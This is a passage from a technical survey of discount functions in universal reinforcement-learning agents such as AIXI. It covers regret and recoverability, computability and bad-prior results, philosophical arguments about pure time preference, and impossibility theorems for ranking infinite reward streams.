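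A suitable rival does exist in ergodic Markov decision processes, which Hutter defines as processes with finitely many states in which some policy keeps returning to every state. The rival for step t ignores the history so far, acts at random for Δ steps, uses those steps to estimate each action's transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for these estimates. Random actions eventually reach every state, and the errors in the estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√Δ. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy depends on the environment but not on the agent's age.

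The loss from this exploration is at most the share of the remaining weight that falls on those Δ steps. For Δ = 100, that share is 63% at every age under γ = 0.99. At age 1,000,000, it is about 5% under the subgeometric discount and 0.01% under the quadratic one. If the horizon grows without bound, Δ can also grow slowly enough that the loss vanishes. The rival's gap then tends to zero, and so does the Bayesian agent's. The Bayesian agent need not explore this wastefully itself, because the proof requires only that the rival could.

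Hutter states the condition as γ_(t+1)/γ_t tending to 1. The quadratic, subgeometric and near-harmonic discounts satisfy it, but geometric discounting does not. The theorem cannot extend to geometric discounting, because a bandit is an ergodic process and the agents above get stuck in one.

Hutter also states that an agent with a known lifetime of m steps and no other discounting can keep its average loss per step to the order of m^(−1/3) by exploring for about m^(2/3) steps. Ignoring constants that depend on the environment, an agent with a lifetime of a million steps would explore for 10,000 of them and lose about 1% of the possible reward.

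These results do not apply to AIXI, because they require every hypothesis in the agent's mixture to be an ergodic process. AIXI's mixture also includes environments with traps, and the unlocking environments that are a problem for the quadratic discount, in which the agent needs a longer trial as it ages.

### Judging a discounting agent without discounting

Each agent's gap depends on its own discount, so comparing agents with different discounts requires a common measure, such as regret. The regret after m steps is the highest expected total reward any policy could have earned in those steps, minus the agent's expected total. All m steps count equally. If regret is sublinear, meaning regret divided by m tends to zero, the agent's average reward approaches the best available.

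The discount still affects regret because it determines which policy the agent tries to follow. Suppose the earlier choice between a steady reward of 1/2 and a steady reward of 1 after a 50-step wait stays open. An agent with γ = 0.95 never starts the wait. That is the best policy by its own weights, so its gap is zero at every step, but its regret is about m/2. An agent with γ = 0.99 starts the wait immediately. A quadratic agent postpones the wait until age 121 and has a regret of 60 however long it lives.

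No discount can guarantee sublinear regret if mistakes are permanent. Leike gives two environments in which the first action determines all future rewards. In the first environment, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the second environment swaps the two actions. After m steps, an agent that cannot tell the environments apart has a regret of m in one of them if it chooses deterministically, and at least m/2 in one of them if it chooses at random.

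Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, and another follows any policy until step t and the best policy from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected normalised values at step t tends to zero as t grows, even for the worst choice of the earlier policy.

Whether an environment meets this condition depends on the discount. Suppose an agent that would otherwise earn 1 at every step makes a mistake at step t and needs 100 steps without reward to repair it. Under the quadratic discount, the agent loses a fraction 100/(t + 100) of its value, which tends to zero as t grows. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, the loss stays at 63%. Leike and colleagues note that geometric discounting requires the environment to allow ever faster recovery, which is a very strong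 demand. If the horizon grows without bound, every ergodic process of Hutter's kind is recoverable. Bandits are recoverable under any discount, since the agent can change arms at once.

### From small gaps to small regret

The main theorem on regret by Leike and colleagues connects these ideas. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable, its regret is sublinear, provided that the discount meets three conditions:

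- every weight is positive;
- the weights decrease over time;
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, so that H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε.

The first two conditions prevent the agent from ignoring some steps. If every second weight were zero, the agent could lose half of its rewards without lowering its value. Geometric and subgeometric discounting meet all three conditions, while the quadratic and near-harmonic discounts fail the third.

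The proof considers a competitor that earns as much as possible in the first m steps. Optimality in mean and recoverability together imply that, from some step t₀ onwards, the competitor's normalised value exceeds the agent's by less than ε. A rearrangement of the discounted sums turns this into a bound on regret:

regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H_m(ε)

The last term allows for rewards after step m. The agent may have given up some reward earlier to get more after step m, and regret at step m includes the loss but not the later gain. For ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000,000, this term is about 0.05% of m under γ = 0.99 and 0.9% under the subgeometric discount. Under the quadratic discount it is about 100 times m, so the bound is useless.

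Leike and colleagues warn that the theorem can fail if the horizon grows in proportion to age, because the agent might infinitely often spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring. But if the agent is optimal in mean, the probability that such an exploration loses substantial reward must tend to zero. Regret is an expected value, so the expected reward lost to these explorations becomes a vanishing fraction of m.

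A small change to the proof extends it to the quadratic discount. Let the competitor switch after step m to the policy that is best under the agent's discount. By recoverability, its prospects from then on are worse than the agent's by at most a small ε. The last term of the bound then shrinks to about ε · Γ_(m+1)/γ_m, which is εm for the quadratic discount. The rearrangement adds at most another 2εm, so regret is at most about t₀ + 3εm. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, regret is sublinear. The same argument covers all power discounts. It closely follows Hutter's proof that if the discounted value converges, so does the average reward, provided the horizon grows at most linearly with age.

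Under the near-harmonic discount, however, an agent can be optimal by its own discount without having sublinear regret. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent pulls the zero-reward arm from step k to step 2k − 1 for k = 2², 2⁴, 2⁸, 2¹⁶, 2³² and so on, and otherwise pulls the good arm. By the end of each run of bad pulls, it has lost at least half of the reward it could have earned. But the run that starts at 2¹⁶ holds only about 6% of the discount weight remaining when it begins, and the one that starts at 2³² about 3%. The agent's gap tends to zero because its horizon grows so fast that even a run of losses as long as its whole past eventually has negligible weight.

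Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. In the same bandit, the geometric agent that blunders only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of 20 after a million steps, but its gap does not tend to zero. Under the other three discounts in the table below, the gap tends to zero.

The table sets these results beside those for all computable environments. "Refuted" means that a proof or counterexample rules out the general statement.

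| Statement | Geometric | Subgeometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Refuted |
| Some policy is optimal in mean in all computable environments | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Some randomised policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments | Proved | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
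| A Bayesian agent for ergodic Markov decision processes is self-optimising | Refuted | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Every ergodic Markov decision process is recoverable | Refuted | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Optimality in mean implies sublinear regret in recoverable environments | Proved | Proved | Proved, by the extended argument | Refuted |

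## Computability, bad priors and intelligence scores

The optimality theorems are about how well a policy performs, not whether a machine could follow it. No program can follow AIXI's policy exactly. Whether a program can approximate it depends partly on the discount function and on the definition of value for an endless future.

### How close a program can get to AIXI

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research. A function is limit computable if some program keeps revising its answer and the answers converge to the correct one, even if nobody can tell when they are close.

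The table gives upper bounds on how hard several versions of AIXI are to compute. Level 1 would mean computable, and level 2 means limit computable. Level 3 means limit computable with a device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, and level 4 requires a stronger device.

| Which rewards count | Discount | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in histories that do not end early | Finite lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
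| Only those in histories that do not end early | Infinite, discounted | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Every reward the agent receives | Finite lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Every reward the agent receives | Infinite, discounted | Level 3 | Level 2 |

For a single fixed lifetime m, the question would be trivial, because a program could store the best policy for m steps in a finite table. The finite-lifetime rows therefore show whether a single program can work for every m.

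Exact optimality is harder to compute because of ties. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the values of two actions. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate for the better action eventually stays higher. If both are 0.5, the estimates may change places forever, so the program never settles on an action. Either action would do, but the program can't establish that they are tied. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by accepting any action whose value is close enough to the best.

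How close to optimal each choice must be depends on the discount. Leike and Hutter's proof applies the same tolerance to every choice, but small losses add up. With γ = 0.99, the current step carries 1% of the remaining weight, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 per choice could give up every reward it is offered. A tolerance of 0.0001 would limit the total loss to 0.01. Under the quadratic discount, no fixed tolerance is small enough, because the current step's share of the remaining weight tends to zero. The proof works for every discount if the tolerance halves at each step, and they note that it may shrink at any computable rate.

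The other obstacle comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite future, which adds up the rewards in histories that last at least m steps, then lets m grow. If the environment stops producing percepts, as some in AIXI's mixture do, the history contributes nothing, not even the rewards the agent has already received. By this definition, the agent should prefer an action that gives a reward of 0.01 followed by rewards of 0 forever to one that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment.

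The usual definition is recursive and makes value a weighted average of the current reward and the value of what follows. It counts both rewards and favours the reward of 1. It also makes value easier to approximate. A program can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's mixture only from below, by running more and more hypotheses. Under the recursive definition, looking further ahead can only add reward, so the program can run more hypotheses and extend its horizon at the same time. Under the original definition, looking further ahead can also lower the value, because more histories end. A finite lifetime avoids this difficulty by fixing how far ahead the program must look.

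A program can approximate an AIXI with an infinite horizon by using the recursive definition and allowing a small tolerance. Leike extends the method to BayesExp, which stays weakly optimal if its horizon meets the same kind of condition as before.

### Why the discount should be computable

The result for AIXI requires only that a program can approximate the discount weights from below, so it covers even the incomputable discount 2^(−K(k)). In a known, computable environment, a program can compute a policy within ε of the best one, provided it can work out the effective horizon. Lower bounds on the weights are not enough for that, because they never rule out a large weight further ahead.

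The planner must be able to compute the remaining weight Γ_t as well as the weight of each step. This is possible for every discount in the opening table, but being able to compute each weight doesn't guarantee it. For example, suppose we number all computer programs, and each program n that halts adds 2^(−n) to the weight of the step at which it halts. We can compute the weight of step t to any precision by running programs for t steps, and the weights add up to at most 1. But once the remaining weight is below 2^(−n), program n will never halt if it hasn't already. A method for computing the horizon would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

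### Scrambling the first actions

AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine whose programs describe the environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct reference machines that make AIXI behave badly. Their strongest results require a finite lifetime.

Suppose all the discount weight lies within the first m steps and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. We can build a new machine from an ordinary one by adding m extra bits to the start of every program. The new machine runs the rest of the program as before, but flips the agent's action at step t if the t-th extra bit is 1. It is still universal, because any program from the old machine works exactly as it did before if the m extra bits are all zeros.

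All 2^m patterns of extra bits have the same weight in the new prior, so each action has an even chance of being flipped before it reaches the environment. If the environment rewards action 1 and not action 0, the agent expects a reward of 1/2 from either. It can't improve on this by learning, because knowing one bit doesn't help it predict the next. All policies therefore have the same value, so all are optimal.

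An agent whose discount function gives weight to steps after m would still care what it does once the scrambling stops. But at step 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most Γ_(m+1)/Γ_1. Scrambling the first 459 actions brings this bound below 1% for γ = 0.99, and scrambling the first 99 brings it to 1% under the quadratic discount.

### A prior that enforces a policy

The second construction also works when the discount weights continue forever. For any computable policy π and a small number ε, it uses an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever from the first departure. Leike and Hutter combine this environment with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, so for ε = 0.01 the agent is 99% confident that departing from π will be punished.

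While the agent follows π, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no observation changes their odds. The expected value of departing from π is less than ε, because the agent expects zero reward if the punishment is real and at most 1 if it is not. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. It may forever pull a bandit arm that rarely gives a reward. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2.

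With a finite lifetime, this prior can enforce any deterministic policy π completely. There are finitely many histories, and π has a positive expected value after each one, so ε can be set below the smallest of these values. This works even if π is uncomputable, because its first m steps fit in a finite table. With endless weights, the expected value may fall towards zero as the history grows, and AIXI may eventually depart from π. The prior can still enforce π until the remaining weight is negligible, which brings AIXI's value at step 1 arbitrarily close to π's in every environment.

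The punishment can deter the agent only if the agent expects some reward from obeying. Suppose again that π predicts every third bit correctly, and the agent has learned that obeying will bring two rewards of 0 before the next reward of 1. Obeying then has a value of γ²/(1 + γ + γ²), which is 0.33 for γ = 0.99, 0.14 for γ = 0.5 and 0.009 for γ = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, obedience is guaranteed for the first two agents but not for the third. An agent that counts only the next reward expects no reward from obeying, so it tries the other prediction. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction when its horizon is one step.

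Greater patience does not help against a permanent punishment. In the earlier bandit, the agent gave up one step's reward to test arm B, and a longer horizon made that loss small relative to the possible gain. Here, by disobeying, the agent risks all the remaining weight, so the possible loss grows with the horizon as fast as the possible gain. If the agent expects 0.3 from obeying and is 99% sure of the punishment, obeying is better under every discount.

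The loss from a punishment can depend on its timing, though. An old agent with quadratic discounting would lose almost nothing from a punishment of only n steps, but age would not reduce the loss for an agent with geometric discounting. Leike and Hutter accordingly name ergodic Markov decision processes with an unbounded horizon as an exception to their bad-prior results.

If the punishment were permanent but began one step late, a departure that gave a reward of 1 immediately would have a value of at least γ_t/Γ_t. This bound is 0.01 at every age for γ = 0.99, but 1/2 at step 1 under the quadratic discount. A quadratic agent that expected a value of 0.3 from obeying would depart at step 1 and discover whether the punishment was real, but at age 100 it would obey.

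### Scoring intelligence from the first step

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Their version leaves discounting to the environments, as does *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023). Leike and Hutter use an explicit discount:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π(empty history)

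Here w_ν is the prior weight of environment ν, and the value is the normalised value at step 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same prior and discount as the score.

A lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI. If it copies AIXI for k steps and then repeats one action forever, its score falls short of AIXI's by at most Γ_(k+1)/Γ_1, so it only needs to cover the effective horizon at step 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1%, the table must cover 459 steps if γ = 0.99 and 99 under the quadratic discount. Even with two possible percepts per step, a 99-step table needs about 6 × 10^29 entries, far too many to build. Still, the agent's behaviour after the covered steps hardly affects its score. Asymptotic optimality has the opposite defect of ignoring the early steps.

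The discount also determines how agents rank. In the earlier example from *Universal Intelligence*, a quick agent earns 0.9 at every step, while a patient one averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1. Suppose they do this in environments with a total prior weight of 10% and earn equal rewards in all others. The table gives their values in the environments where they differ.

| Discount | Steps holding 99% of the weight at the start | Quick agent | Patient agent |
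|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | 99 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Near-harmonic | about 4 × 10^20 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The quick agent's overall score is 0.034 higher than the patient agent's with γ = 0.99, but 0.004 lower with γ = 0.999. The quick agent scores much higher under the quadratic and near-harmonic discounts, although their horizons grow without limit. This is because the score uses only the weights at step 1, when both discounts put about half of their weight on the first reward.

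Some rankings do not depend on such choices. If one agent's expected total reward so far, averaged over the environments, is at least as high as another's at every step, it scores at least as high under every discount whose weights never increase. The quick agent's total is ahead only until step 640, so neither agent meets this condition.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) faced the same choice in turning the score into a practical test. Legg and Veness could not use Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, because there is no way to know whether a randomly chosen program will stay within it. They also rejected geometric discounting, because it gives the least weight to the later steps, when an agent has probably learned the most. Instead, they used undiscounted rewards over trials of a fixed length. This is a finite-lifetime discount, and the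 trial length can decide the ranking. For example, the quick agent would win a trial of 500 steps and the patient agent a trial of 1,000.

### The reference machine and the discount

*Universal Intelligence* objects to the geometric discount partly because each value of its free parameter would give a different definition of intelligence. The paper's intelligence score still depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, and any ε > 0, some reference machine gives the policy a score within ε of the maximum.

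The choice of machine matters less for prediction. One universal machine can run another's programs after reading a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits. The number of errors in predicting a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of its shortest program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number to this bound. But this invariance theorem may be of little benefit to a short-sighted agent. If a 500-bit translator allowed 500 extra errors, those errors could fill the first 500 steps, which hold more than 99% of the weight for γ = 0.99.

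Nobody has found an invariance theorem for AIXI, and the prior that enforces a policy shows that none can hold for all universal machines. For ε = 0.01, the translator from the ordinary machine to the bad one needs only about 7 bits, yet switching machines can permanently change AIXI's behaviour. The change can be permanent because AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed.

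A limited form of invariance does hold for discounts. Suppose the ratio between two discounts' weights varies by at most a factor of c over all steps. Since rewards are not negative, the best policy under one discount achieves at least 1/c of the best value under the other. If a reward of 1 is available at every step, as in predicting a computable sequence, a policy's shortfall from 1 under one discount is at most c times its shortfall under the other. The shortfall therefore tends to zero under both discounts or neither.

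In other environments, a gap can remain forever. One example uses the quadratic discount and a copy that doubles the weight of every even step, so that c is 2. At each odd step, the agent chooses between a reward of 0.7 now and 0.5 at the next step. The quadratic agent always takes the 0.7, but under the doubled weights the 0.5 is better from step 5 onwards. Measured with those weights, the quadratic agent's gap approaches 0.1.

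Most of the disputed discounts fail even this condition. The ratio of 0.999^t to 0.99^t grows without limit, as does the ratio between two power discounts with different exponents. Discounts have no equivalent of the relation between universal machines, each of which can simulate any other by adding a fixed number of bits to the program.

Attempts to find a natural reference machine have also failed. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Müller, who looked for a stable way to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine, much as counting a power discount from a shared date moves the choice to the date. But an agent that explores enough can discover that its prior's predictions are wrong, whereas no observation can count against a discount, because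 a discount makes no predictions.

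## Whether an agent can treat all times alike

Over an endless future, an agent cannot give every time step the same weight, so a designer cannot use equal weights to avoid an arbitrary choice of discount. Dividing a summable discount by its total gives weights that add up to 1 and so form a probability distribution over time steps. A uniform distribution would give every step the same weight c, but the weights would add up to 0 if c were 0 and to infinity if c were positive.

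Every summable discount therefore favours some steps over others. If a step holds a thousandth of the total weight, at most 999 other steps can hold as much, so it counts for more than each of the infinitely many steps that remain. Any such discount also puts at least 99% of its weight on some finite stretch, leaving at most 1% for the whole future after it. Because the sum is finite, the share of the weight beyond step n, Γ_(n+1)/Γ_1, tends to zero as n grows and eventually falls below 1%.

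A designer could put most of the weight around step 1,000,000 instead of on the earliest steps. The weights can also be almost equal over any finite stretch. With γ = 1 − 10^(−8), the weights of the first million steps differ by only 1%. The fact that the weights cannot all be equal therefore does not justify choosing γ = 0.9, which makes a reward at step 100 count about 34,000 times less than one at step 1.

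### The case against pure time preference

Pure time preference means caring less about a reward only because it comes later. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces the objection to this preference to Plato's *Protagoras*, which recommends an "art of measurement" to overcome the urge to discount the distant future.

Sidgwick (1907) gives the classic modern statement in *The Methods of Ethics*: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." In his view, a person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, or care more about a later week because they will be better able to enjoy it, but the difference in date alone must not count. He does not derive this principle from anything else, and finds it as self-evident as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals. He also applies it across people, on the grounds that the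 date at which someone lives does not change the value of their happiness.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He nevertheless worked out the case of a constant discount rate, and in doing so anticipated part of Strotz's result. He observed that if the rate were higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. Even a rate of about 0.7% a year halves the weight of an enjoyment every century and divides it by about a thousand in a millennium.

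Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that pure time preference is irrational within one person's life, because the person does not treat all moments as equally parts of that life, and unjust between generations, because the living use their position in time to favour themselves. He also argues from symmetry that if future events seem less important now, present events will seem less important in the future, and neither view has more authority than the other. With γ = 0.99 and distance measured from step 1, a reward at step 100 counts for 0.37 of a reward at step 1. Measuring backwards from step 100 reverses the proportions.

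Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the agony just as much when it comes. He is time-inconsistent because he starts to care about the pain once Tuesday arrives. An agent that always gave zero weight to every seventh step would be time-consistent, but its preference would look just as arbitrary.

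*‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes the time-neutral position as claiming that preferences that depend on mere distance in time are arbitrary, and that they reduce the pleasure people can expect by their own standards. The second claim is weaker for a universal agent, so the argument has to rest mostly on the first. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 takes a reward of 0.5 now instead of a reward of 1 in ten steps. This halves its undiscounted total, but that is a loss by its own standards only if it cares about the undiscounted total. If the agent lives forever, that total may also be infinite whichever reward it takes.

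In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects a bias towards the near future should also reject the common preference for having pains in the past and pleasures in the future. This preference wouldn't affect a universal agent's choice of policy. Its past rewards are the same whatever it does from now on, so counting them would add the same constant to the value of every policy.

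### In defence of impatience

One reply is that preferences need no justification. Someone may prefer earlier rewards just as they may prefer apples to pears. Sidgwick saw room for this reply when he wrote that if an egoist can ask why they should give up their own happiness for someone else's, it must also be legitimate to ask why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater future one. The reply applies to an artificial agent at least as well as to a person, but it defends every discount function equally, including one that gives zero weight to every seventh step. Most people want to accept some time preferences and reject others, but in *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2024) finds it surprisingly hard to explain what would justify the distinction.

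Another defence concerns personal identity. Sidgwick asked why, if the self is only a connected series of feelings, as Hume believed, one part of the series should care about another part any more than about another series. Parfit later argued that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves, such as memory, intentions and character, come in degrees. People might then reasonably care less about their distant selves because the connections are weaker. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung (2023) argues that since we discount our own distant future, there is a point in the future beyond which we ought to care less about our own well-being than about other people's present well-being.

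This defence does not justify discounting for AIXI, which remembers its entire history and never changes its prior, its discount or its way of choosing actions. Its beliefs change only because it learns. The defence fits an agent whose engineers retrain it and alter its aims, although the weights should then fall at each retraining and stay level in between. Weakening links also don't guarantee that the weights have a finite sum. If each step preserves 99% of the remaining links, the weights are geometric and their sum is finite. But if half of the links never fade, every future step keeps at least half of the weight of the present one, and the sum over an endless future is infinite.

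Another objection is that treating all times alike requires people to sacrifice too much now. In Ramsey's model without discounting, the amount saved times the marginal utility of money should equal the gap between current utility and Bliss, the highest attainable utility. In his example, Bliss is 8 units of utility and a family earns £500. If it lives on £200, it gets 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss, and an extra pound is worth 1/60 of a unit. The family should therefore save about £300, since 300 times 1/60 is 5. Ramsey admits that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

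An agent with an endless future and no discount would make much larger sacrifices for later gains. If it earned 0.5 at every step, it would give up a million steps of reward to raise each later reward by 0.000001, although it would need another 500 billion steps to recover the loss. The objection to this sacrifice applies if the rewards stand for benefits to people who live at different times, because the earlier people bear the loss. It does not apply if the rewards are only signals for training an agent. Rawls accepts that a discount can make the resulting policy more reasonable, but he regards it as an ad hoc repair to a mistaken principle. He would instead directly limit what each generation must save for its successors.

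### Why no number will do

The missing uniform distribution rules out equal weights in a weighted sum, but an agent might treat times alike by ranking streams of reward in some other way. A stream is an endless sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) of rewards between 0 and 1. Two conditions express the aim:

- **Anonymity:** swapping the rewards of two steps makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- **Pareto:** a stream with at least as much reward at every step, and more at some step, is better.

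Economists usually apply these conditions to justice between generations, where x_t is the well-being of generation t. Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that they apply equally to one perfectly patient agent with an endless series of payoffs.

Anonymity covers only finitely many swaps, because allowing unlimited rearrangement would contradict Pareto. Suppose one stream has a reward of 1 at every even step and 0 elsewhere, and a second stream is the same except that it also has a 1 at step 1. The second is better by Pareto. But both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so rearranging the first can produce the second, and unlimited anonymity would rank them equally.

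Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking meets both conditions. A simple version of the argument uses the kind of continuity that guaranteed a best policy for utilities over whole histories, where the first n steps determine the utility ever more closely as n grows. By anonymity, a stream with a reward of 1 at step n and 0 everywhere else has the same utility for every n. As n grows, this stream matches the stream of all 0s for a longer opening stretch, so by continuity the two must have the same utility, which contradicts Pareto. Diamond's theorem is stronger because it needs continuity only between streams whose rewards are close at every step at once.

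Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no function from streams to real numbers meets both conditions, even if the function need not be continuous and the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each step: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, and so on.
2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream with a reward of 1 at every step whose fraction is below p, and 0 elsewhere. For p = 0.4 it begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
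3. Let x⁺(p) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. By Pareto, V(x⁺(p)) is greater than V(x(p)), so there is an interval between the two numbers.
4. Take any q greater than p. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so x(q) has all the 1s of x(p) and infinitely many more. If x(q) lacks the 1 that was added to make x⁺(p), a swap can move one of its extra 1s there. The result has every 1 in x⁺(p) and others besides, so V(x(q)) is greater than V(x⁺(p)).
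5. The intervals for different values of p therefore never overlap. Each contains a fraction that belongs to no other interval. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, which is a contradiction.

For example, x(0.45) begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Swapping its first and seventh rewards gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is how x⁺(0.4) begins. But at step 14, which corresponds to the fraction 3/7, x(0.45) has a 1 and x⁺(0.4) has a 0.

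The theorem covers every way of assigning a numerical value, including those that are not weighted sums, so no formula can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity. A discounted sum with positive weights satisfies Pareto but violates anonymity.

### An ordering that nobody can describe

A ranking can put streams in order without giving them numbers, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking meets both conditions. In Zame's sketch of the argument, one stream is better than another if finitely many of its rewards can be rearranged so that it has at least as much reward as the other at every step and more at some step. This partial ranking meets both conditions but leaves many pairs unranked, such as a steady 1/2 and the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …. By a theorem of set theory, the partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of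 choice, which permits infinitely many choices at once without any rule for making them.

Zame proves that no argument can avoid this reliance. His proof is easiest to follow for streams of 0s and 1s produced by independent tosses of a fair coin. Suppose there is a definite probability that the first of two such streams is better. Reshuffling finitely many rewards in either stream does not change which is better, so by a standard theorem this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream is better with the same probability. They cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams tie with probability 1.

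So some stream z ties with almost every coin-toss stream. Reversing the first toss of every coin-toss stream leaves the tosses fair and independent, so almost all the new streams should tie with z too. But by Pareto, reversing a toss makes a stream strictly better or worse, so no stream can tie with z both before and after the change. The supposed probability therefore does not exist. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-measurable.

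Zame concludes that nobody can prove such a ranking exists from the usual axioms of set theory if the full axiom of choice is replaced with a weaker principle that suffices for most of economics and classical analysis. He also proves that nobody can define a particular ranking by a formula and then prove that it meets both conditions. He further claimed that these rankings never strictly rank more than a negligible share of pairs. In a correction to his paper, Greinecker and Nielsen refute this claim with a ranking that meets both conditions and has almost no ties, but they confirm the main theorems.

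Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Any such ranking yields a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. Proving that such a collection exists also requires the axiom of choice. In the 2009 working paper of the same title, Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of a non-constructive existence proof to news of a treasure without its location, and adds that in this case it is certain nobody will ever reveal the location. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, show that these rankings need more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable sets or Lauwers's collections do.

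For a universal agent, this is worse than incomputability, because a program can approximate the incomputable weights 2^(−K(k)) from below, but Svensson's theorem does not specify a ranking to approximate. Even with such a ranking, an agent choosing between two policies with coin-toss rewards could not say how likely one was to turn out better than the other.

### The exits and their prices

*Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys many ways to respond to these results. The table compares some of the main options for an agent.

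| Way of ranking | Anonymity | Pareto | Ranks every pair | Gives a number | Explicit description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, all weights positive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average, lower limit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Svensson's ordering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal weights over a known finite lifetime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

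Giving up Pareto means that some improvements no longer raise a stream's rank. Under the long-run average, this can happen even when the reward improves at every step. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … has a long-run average of 0, so it ties with a reward of 0 forever. Zame's theorem shows that, when rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, every measurable, complete and transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity sometimes fails to rank a stream above one that is worse at every step.

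The overtaking criterion keeps both conditions but leaves some streams incomparable. In Zame's version, one stream is better than another if, from some step onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. The patient agent that explores for 80 steps before earning 1 at every step therefore beats the quick agent that always earns 0.9. But the repeating streams 1, 0, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, … keep overtaking each other forever, so neither is better. The same happens with probability 1 for two streams of coin tosses. An agent could rank the coin-toss streams as equal by comparing their expected running totals, but it still could not rank the repeating streams.

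Overtaking does not guarantee a best policy either. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, every stopping time is worse than a later one, and never stopping is worse than all of them. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no assignment of numbers to reward streams can reproduce the overtaking ranking. A variant that requires only that the running total be ahead from some step onwards also retains some impatience. Lauwers notes that it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, although both add up to 1. Checking first whether the sum of the differences converges can avoid this.

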